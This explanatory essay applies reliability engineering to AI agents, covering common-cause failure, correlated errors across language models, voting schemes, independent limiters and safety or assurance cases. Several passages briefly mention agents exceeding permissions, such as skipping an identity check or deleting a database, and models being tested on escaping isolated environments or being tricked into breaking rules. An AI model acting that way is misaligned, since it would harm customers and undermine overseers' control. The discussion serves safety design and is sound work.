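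Suppose a chemical tank has two shutdown channels, each with its own sensor, computer and valve, and either one can stop the inflow. Each channel fails on 1% of demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 0.01%, of demands, a hundredfold improvement over a single channel.

But one technician may have calibrated both sensors wrongly, or one frost may freeze both valves. Engineers call this common-cause failure. They usually describe it with the beta factor, $\beta$, the share of a channel's failures that disable every channel at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on the lifetimes of redundant systems, credits the beta factor to Fleming and notes that it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508. If each channel fails with probability $p$, both fail with probability

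$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With a 10% shared portion, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%. Both channels therefore fail together on about 0.11% of demands, nearly 11 times as often as independent channels would.

| Shared portion of failures ($\beta$) | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.020% | 50 times |
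| 5% | 0.059% | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.108% | 9 times |
| 20% | 0.206% | 5 times |
| 50% | 0.503% | 2 times |

In well-designed redundant equipment, typically 1% to 10% of a channel's failures affect all channels at once, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*. This share, called β, is higher when the channels share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Adding channels doesn't remove these shared failures, so redundancy can't reduce the failure probability by more than a factor of $1/\beta$. If each channel has a 1% chance of failing and β is 10%, a third channel lowers the system's failure probability only from 0.108% to 0.100%.

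A shutdown needs only one working channel, but when two agents propose different refunds, their answers don't show which is right. Designers therefore use three agents and take the majority answer. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to this arrangement and counts the system as failed whenever two agents fail. This is slightly pessimistic, since two wrong agents may give different answers. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, the majority fails on 2.8% if the failures are independent, 3.3% if a tenth of them are shared and 5.7% if half are. If the voter, the program that combines the answers, picks wrongly 1% of the time, the system fails at least that often, however many agents vote.

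### Programs by separate programmers

Running a program on a second computer doesn't protect against faults in the program, because both copies have them. Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write their own programs from one specification and the system votes on the results. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without talking to one another, each wrote a program for a simulated missile-launch decision from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000, so two independent versions of average quality would fail together on about one input in two million. Versions failed together far more often than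 independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a few kinds of mistake accounted for most of the coincident failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the coincident failures to ambiguous passages that the programmers read in the same way and to similar designs and reasoning.

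The experiment started a debate about its credibility, although Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. A more lasting reply was that versions don't have to be independent to be useful. Littlewood and Miller argued that teams could gain reliability by deliberately using different development methods, and the software researcher Les Hatton later argued that several versions can beat one even if some failures coincide. In the table above, channels that share a tenth of their failures are still nine times better than one, which supports Hatton's argument.

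If the versions' failures aren't independent, however, engineers can't calculate how reliable the combination is. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million inputs and receive one input a second. If they fail independently, the majority fails about $10^{-8}$ times per hour. If nobody knows how their failures are related, Butler and Finelli put the figure anywhere between zero and about $10^{-2}$. Testing doesn't narrow this range much. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no such failures.

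### Language models that make the same mistake

Using models from different companies as separate channels may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark two correct models wrong for giving the same answer.

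These figures measure how often two wrong models agree, but a vote also depends on how often both are wrong at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the combined effect. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models in the vote explain part of the shortfall, but not most of it, because 15 models that were each right 80% of the time and erred independently would have a correct majority on 99.6% of questions.

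The choice of models greatly affects how often they make the same error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at four pairs of models on very hard science questions. When at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time in the most similar pair and 2.1% in the least similar. If the two models in a pair are wrong equally often, each repeats at most about 63% of the other's errors in the most similar pair and 4% in the least similar. That 4% would be within the normal range for industrial equipment, at least on these questions.

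Reviewers' errors can also be correlated. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine model judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes, and converts this to a beta factor (the share of failures that redundant units have in common) of about 0.46. If two such reviewers each miss 10% of faults, 4.9% of faults get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

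Giving agents the same information can be worse than giving them the same model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports Monte Carlo trials (repeated random runs) in which three agents decided each task by majority vote. Without a common fault, the group failed on 0.2% to 1.3% of tasks, depending on the type of fault. When all three agents received the same faulty observation, the group failed on 99.6%, and when they shared an error in computation, it failed on 82%. If a faulty observation affected only one task in 100, the group's overall failure rate would rise from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Sending the same customer record to three models therefore protects against misreadings of the record, but not against errors in it.

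### A million steps, three votes at a time

The strongest evidence for voting comes from MAKER, a system that Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi without an error. They gave each of the roughly one million moves to a fresh agent, which received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. A program repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

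If each vote is wrong with probability $e$, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative (the worst case), an answer that has to lead by $k$ votes is wrong with probability

$$\frac{e^k}{e^k + (1-e)^k} \approx e^k$$

The error rate for short answers was on the order of one in 1,000. A single agent with that rate would almost certainly fail long before the end of the puzzle. With a lead of three, a move goes wrong about once in a billion times, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is about 99.9%.

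Each move needs at least three votes, and most need only three, so the puzzle takes at least 3.1 million model calls. The number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of moves, because longer puzzles need slightly more votes per move. At the same error rate, a billion-move puzzle would need a lead of four votes for a 95% chance of success, or about four billion calls. Voting works poorly with large steps. An agent that handled 10,000 moves at a time would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so there would rarely be a correct answer to vote for. Small steps also suit cheap models. Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which they estimated saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

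The calculation assumes that wrong votes are independent. If one error in a thousand were a mistake that every copy makes, about one move in a million would go wrong despite the voting, and the puzzle would fail about 65% of the time. The researchers ran the same 10,000 moves twice and found no move that went wrong both times. By the rule of three, this shows only that fewer than three moves in 10,000 have such repeated errors, so the full puzzle could still contain up to about 300.

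Some repeated errors appeared in the full run, where the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Many occurred in very long or badly formatted answers. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong. The program therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked again. This removed some of the repeated errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

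MAKER depends on several features of the puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy, each move had one correct answer, and a program could check whether two answers matched exactly. Exact matching would rarely work for replies to an angry customer, because two good replies will almost never match word for word. The paper suggests that a language model could judge whether different answers mean the same thing, but the judge's mistakes would then limit the system's reliability. Agents also have to vote before any of them acts, because otherwise three agents could each send the customer the same refund.

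Some office work meets these conditions. Three agents can copy the same ten fields from an invoice, and a program can compare the amounts to the cent. Voting would catch a random slip by one agent, but all three may misread a smudged 3 as an 8.

### A limit that gives the agent no credit

Process engineers have an approach that doesn't depend on the agent's error rate. They let the agent run the equipment, assume that it may do the worst thing at any time, and have a simple conventional function prevent the harm. ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety includes this arrangement among the uses of AI it describes.

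Suppose an agent at a waterworks adjusts the chlorine dose all day, and the company can tolerate at most one dangerous overdose in 1,000 years. A separate limiter measures the chlorine in the outgoing water and switches the chlorine pump to a preset safe rate if the level passes a fixed maximum.

The company could take the agent's usual accuracy into account when deciding how reliable the limiter must be. If records suggested that the agent would cause an overdose once in ten years without the limiter, the limiter could be allowed to fail on one demand in 100, which is in the SIL 1 band. But if a model update made the agent's dangerous errors ten times as frequent, overdoses would be about ten times as frequent as the company can tolerate.

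With no credit, the engineers assume that the agent is always trying to overdose the water. An overdose then happens as soon as the limiter fails, so the limiter has to fail dangerously less than once in 1,000 years:

$$\frac{10^{-3}\ \text{per year}}{8{,}760\ \text{hours per year}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

That is in the SIL 2 band for continuous use, which is one level stricter, but the calculation no longer includes the agent's error rate. The company can therefore change the model without changing this part of the safety case.

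Redundancy works well here because the limiters are simple. Suppose a cheaper limiter fails dangerously once in a million hours, about nine times the target rate. The company installs two, tests them every year, and finds that they share 10% of their failures. The shared failures contribute $10^{-7}$ per hour. Cases where one limiter fails while the other has an undetected failure add about $0.07 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. The pair just meets the target. If they shared 20% of their failures, the rate would be nearly twice the target.

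The limiter also needs its own sensor and a maximum that the agent cannot change. If the agent and the limiter shared a chlorine sensor that read too low, the agent would raise the dose and the limiter would not stop it.

For a refund agent, the counterpart is a permission check in the payment system. The check could reject any refund that is over \$100 or would bring the day's total above \$5,000, which limits the daily loss whatever the agent misunderstands. The daily cap is essential because an agent can make thousands of small refunds in a day.

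### What a fixed limit can't recognise

The chlorine limiter stops the agent from adding too much chlorine but not too little, so the waterworks needs a second limit at the lower end. It also can't protect people by switching the pump off, because untreated water is dangerous too. A limiter needs a safe state to move to, and some tasks have none.

Other hazards have no quantity that a limit can check. An \$80 refund to the wrong customer passes both caps, and a normal dose of a medicine passes a dose limit even if it is for another patient. A limit on individual actions doesn't stop a series of permitted deletions that together remove every backup, and it doesn't detect when the agent fails to act when it should.

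Designers can also set a limit in the wrong place. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point to a branch of safety engineering, first developed for road vehicles, that deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. These may come from a gap in the specification or a function that isn't good enough for the situation. A limiter built from the same incomplete list of hazards as the agent's instructions will miss the same ones.

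For hazards that no limit covers, the system is only as reliable as the agent and whoever checks its work. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 refunds a month, 100 of them wrong, and a cap on refund size blocks five of the wrong ones. The cap may prevent most of the financial loss, but 95 customers still get a wrong refund.

### Calculating a bound for the whole system

Several recent papers try to calculate how safe an agent is with all its safeguards. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks for an agent that controls, for example, a care-home robot. The first compares the plan with the user's request and the rules before the robot moves. The second checks whether the system is certified for the current conditions in the building, and the third enforces limits on speed, distance and force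 while the robot works. Each check covers a different kind of danger, so a run is safe only if all three work.

The paper assumes for illustration that the checks work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. In the worst case, the failures never overlap, so they add up to 23% and leave 77% of runs safe. This lower bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, $0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.92$, or 78.7%, of runs would be safe. The paper's preferred figure is 85.7%, which assumes that the second and third checks do better (94% and 96%) on plans that have passed the earlier ones.

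The 94% is inconsistent with the paper's other numbers. A second exact formula gives 82.6%, but two exact formulas should agree. They differ because the 94% implies that the first two checks fail together in 4.3% of runs, while the second formula uses 2%. The paper also presents 83.0% as a lower bound, although it is higher than the 82.6%. It is an upper bound, because its formula leaves out runs in which all three checks fail. Only the 77% is a safe claim from these inputs.

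Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the inputs well. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, and several checks may use the same language model. They suggest basing the force and speed limits on a model of the robot's physics that shares nothing with the language model.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) calculates a risk score and divides it by the effect of the safeguards. In its simulation of a warehouse robot with corrupted sensor data, the safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds by a factor of 1.5, to about 51%. The final score, 2,563,283, isn't in units of money or injury, so it can help rank designs but can't show that a design meets a target. Under the paper's method, engineers can multiply the effects of several safeguards only as an approximation, when the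 safeguards act on separate steps of the path to an accident. Two safeguards that each halve the risk may not cut it to a quarter together if they rely on the same sensor.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) combines test results for each agent in a chain into a lower limit on how often the whole chain succeeds. The limit holds whether or not the agents fail independently. For a chain, dropping the assumption of independence lowers the limit only slightly. Ten agents that each succeed 99% of the time complete 90.4% of tasks if their failures are independent, and at least 90% if they are not.

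Assuming the worst case also removes the entire benefit of a backup channel. Two channels that each fail on 1% of demands fail together on 0.01% if they are independent, but on 1% in the worst case, the same as one channel alone. A company can therefore claim credit for a second channel only if it has evidence of how much the two have in common. This evidence is easier to provide for an agent and a chlorine limiter than for two agents that read the same instructions.

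## Should engineers carry over the numbers, or the methods behind them?

An operator can list an agent's hazards, add guards and allow for common-cause failure without adopting any failure rate from aviation or process engineering. Researchers disagree about how much of this practice suits language models and whether to adopt the failure rates too.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton adopt safety engineers' concerns but not their numerical limits. The classical definition of reliability requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and they argue that agents have none of these yet. An agent can reach the right result by unsafe means, and it may encounter websites and tools its designers never listed. They therefore measure how agents behave now and expect formal definitions to follow, much as software engineers counted defects before they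 had a theory of reliability.

### Twelve measures and fifteen models

| Dimension | What the group measures | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of the same task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the request has different wording | Simulated faults, renamed fields and five rewordings of each request |
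| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate (calibration), is higher on tasks it gets right (discrimination), and how it scores on both together | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do | A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run |

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26. Finding errors in nearly half the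 tasks, even though each has only one correct end state, supports the group's point that failure is hard to define.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Tool faults and renamed fields did little damage, but rewording a request did more, and several models performed much worse on GAIA as a result.

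Recent models' average confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but their confidence on individual tasks often didn't help identify which ones they had failed. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that helped identify correct answers, and only modestly. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

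The good results with faulty tools are less impressive than they look. The test program made 20% of tool calls fail, but according to the published outline of its code, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would have seen a fault on about 2% of its calls.

Using five runs also makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of passing each attempt should score 0 for outcome consistency, but it can't pass exactly half of five runs, and its average score is 0.2. The same effect makes any improvement on this measure look a fifth smaller than it is, which may explain a little of the slow progress.

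The group lists other limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, it used only one scaffold for each, and GPT-4o can misjudge violations. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Running models at temperature zero, where possible, may also overstate the consistency of agents that work best at a higher setting.

An overall score of 0.9 does not mean one nine of reliability, because an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets the maximum score for outcome consistency on that task. Engineers therefore cannot convert the overall score into a failure rate or compare it with a SIL.

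### When accuracy makes the other measures redundant

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so a common objection is that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Below that, agents with the same accuracy can fail in different patterns, like the two 90% agents described earlier.

For outcome consistency, the objection holds well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with an average success rate of $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time therefore has little room to be inconsistent. However, accuracy puts no such limit on robustness or severity. The same agent might succeed only 70% of the time when customers word their requests differently, and its few failures might include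 deleting a database.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an agent acting alone when the stakes are high would need three to five nines of accuracy for reliability to stop being a concern. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. The threshold is a judgement, and the post doesn't derive it from the harm a failure could do, as engineers derive a SIL. Their own tests were also far too small to confirm it. By the rule of three, showing three nines takes about 3,000 runs without a failure and showing five takes about 300,000, while each model had 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench and 825 on GAIA.

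The other objection is that some jobs don't need every dimension. A brainstorming agent that offered the same ideas every time would be very consistent but of little use. The group answers that users can reweight the dimensions or leave some out. That works for a company choosing an agent for itself, but less well for comparing suppliers, because each supplier could leave out the dimension on which its agent does worst.

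### The specification nobody can write

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a forum essay by a physicist whose former colleagues built submarine missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a solar probe. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. The essay responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of specifications with acceptable error tolerances.

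According to the physicist, high-reliability engineers know exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters, and what temperatures, vibrations and loads it will meet. They understand how it works well enough to calculate its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They then take many measurements in tests and compare them with the calculations, because a mismatch can reveal a problem nobody had thought of. The solar probe's sensor package worked the first time in the sun's outer atmosphere, although nobody could rehearse the trip.

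The physicist doesn't see how to do this for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because none existed. An AI that could invent one would be valuable because nobody could write its specification. The physicist still regards high-reliability practice as the bare minimum for any system that has to work the first time, and hopes that someone will learn to apply it to an AI's motives instead of its individual actions.

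Although it seems easier to specify what an AI must not do, such as break the law, the physicist argues that a capable AI would find loopholes in any literal list of prohibitions, and that one that followed their spirit wouldn't need a long list. This is a good argument against relying on written instructions to the model. It is weaker against a limit that separate software enforces, such as a cap in a payment system. That limit can have loopholes too, but engineers can look for them in a short program.

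One reader of the essay suggested getting around the problem by aiming for 99.99% success on narrow tasks, such as a single model call that has to withstand certain kinds of hack. The physicist compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour. The car might be 99.99% reliable there but fail in cold rain. The physicist adds that language models can be reliable in this narrow sense without being robust, since nobody has yet built one that users can't trick into breaking its rules. Stating which users and conditions a claim covers, as Zhao recommends, makes this limit explicit but doesn't remove it.

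Another reader recommended the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which start with unwanted outcomes and the states in which they could happen. If lightning must never strike a device, engineers treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent, and don't have to specify everything else the device does. Khlaaf similarly distinguishes a driverless car's ordinary requirements, such as getting into the right lane for a turn, from its safety requirements. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, driving at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than two metres per second squared. Engineers can write and check this requirement without describing everything the car should do.

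A third reader pointed out that engineers can fully understand simple devices around an AI, such as a switch that cuts a data centre's power, even if they can't predict what the AI will do.

The argument that AI lacks a specification is strongest for the open-ended AI the essay describes, and it weakens as the job narrows. An airline can write down its refund rules, though it can't list everything a customer might type. Nobody can calculate the agent's answers from the numbers inside its model, but airlines use spending limits and audits to manage clerks, whose decisions can't be calculated either.

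### What an assurance case contains

Specifications are the weak point in aviation too. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) attributes every accident of a modern aircraft to faulty safety requirements or to mistakes in earlier steps, such as listing the hazards, and none to a failure to check that a system met its requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the engineers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

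*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An assurance case applies the same idea more generally. It starts from a main claim and breaks it down into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to develop the safety case, require that the main claim must be true if all the smaller claims are true.

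The team also records "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim or a piece of evidence. By the end, it must have refuted each one or accepted it as a remaining risk. The team also asks how much each piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether that evidence would fit the opposite claim just as well.

Engineers also need a theory that connects what a test measured to what the team needs to know. A test report may show that an agent passed 130 runs, but the airline needs to know how often the agent will fail with its own customers. Bloomfield and Rushby say that current AI evaluations lack such theories, so tests that treat the model as a black box provide very low confidence. They therefore recommend guards that check an AI's output while it runs, wherever checking an answer is easier than producing it, and compare relying on adjustments to the model itself to having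 a fox guard a henhouse.

An assurance case is an argument, but it should still specify how safe the system is, possibly as a rate such as fewer than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, and how confident people can be in that judgement. About one in 20 cases that deserve 95% confidence would be wrong.

The remaining doubt can matter more than the rate. Suppose an airline is 95% confident that its agent sends at most one wrong refund in 10,000, and the true rate would be one in 100 if the airline is mistaken. It should then expect up to about six wrong refunds in 10,000, because the 5% doubt contributes five of them:

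$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006$$

Some safety arguments don't depend on a failure rate. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, an operator has a better argument that an agent won't delete backups if the agent has no access to them than if it has never deleted one in testing.

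Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that people who write an assurance case want it to succeed, so they tend to become complacent and look for evidence that supports it. Defeaters help only if somebody tries hard to find them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue from long engineering experience and don't compare accident rates for systems developed with and without assurance cases.

### Do AI developers' safety cases set a number?

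AI developers have begun to adopt the term. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is "safe enough", defined as not posing unacceptable risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals to "acceptable levels". Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

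In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It says matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

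According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

None of these standards gives a failure rate, so an outsider cannot tell how much risk would count as unacceptable or how much protection would be insufficient.

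A standard can be strict without a number if it names an event and a period. The FAA, for example, requires that no catastrophic condition be expected during the life of any aircraft of a given type. OpenAI could similarly commit that no model in training will reach the live internet. It already has teams of its strongest models try to reach it and to escape from their isolated test environments. If it published the number of attempts and successes, readers could calculate a failure rate per attempt, though only for the attacks those teams tried.

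### One airline, three sets of demands

Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's customer service agent that makes the three approaches easy to compare. The agent may not refund more than \$500 without a supervisor, change a booking without the customer's confirmation, or open an account before checking the caller's identity.

| | Rabanser and colleagues | High-reliability practice, as the forum essay describes it | Bloomfield and Rushby |
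|---|---|---|---|
| Work before launch | Repeat and reword test requests, simulate tool faults and score the results | Specify what the agent should do in every situation that matters and explain how it works | List the hazards of the whole service, including staff and payments, and argue that the safeguards cover them |
| The \$500 rule | Count how often the agent breaks it | Find a mechanism that engineers understand, such as a check in the payment system | Use such a check and give evidence that the agent can't get around it |
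| What would stop the launch | A score below the minimum the airline has set | Nobody can predict the model's behaviour from how it works | A serious doubt that nobody has refuted or accepted |

Under a strict reading of high-reliability practice, the airline could not let a language model act alone. That restriction would be reasonable for flight controls but excessive for a \$40 refund, which the airline can reverse or write off.

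In one of the group's examples, a caller gives a booking reference without being asked, so the agent skips the identity check and then changes the booking correctly. Because the caller turns out to be the account holder, this counts as a success for accuracy but a violation for compliance. In an assurance case, the possibility of a stranger guessing a booking reference would be a defeater. The airline could refute it by making customers log in before the agent can open their accounts, so that the model no longer decides whether to check their identity.

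A login doesn't prevent small refunds to the right customer for the wrong amount. Whichever approach the airline prefers, it needs to measure how often the agent makes this mistake, which it could do by testing the agent on a random sample of the airline's past requests. It would also have to decide what error rate is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest being stricter the more the agent does alone, so the airline could accept more errors while a clerk still approves each refund, provided the clerk has time to check them.
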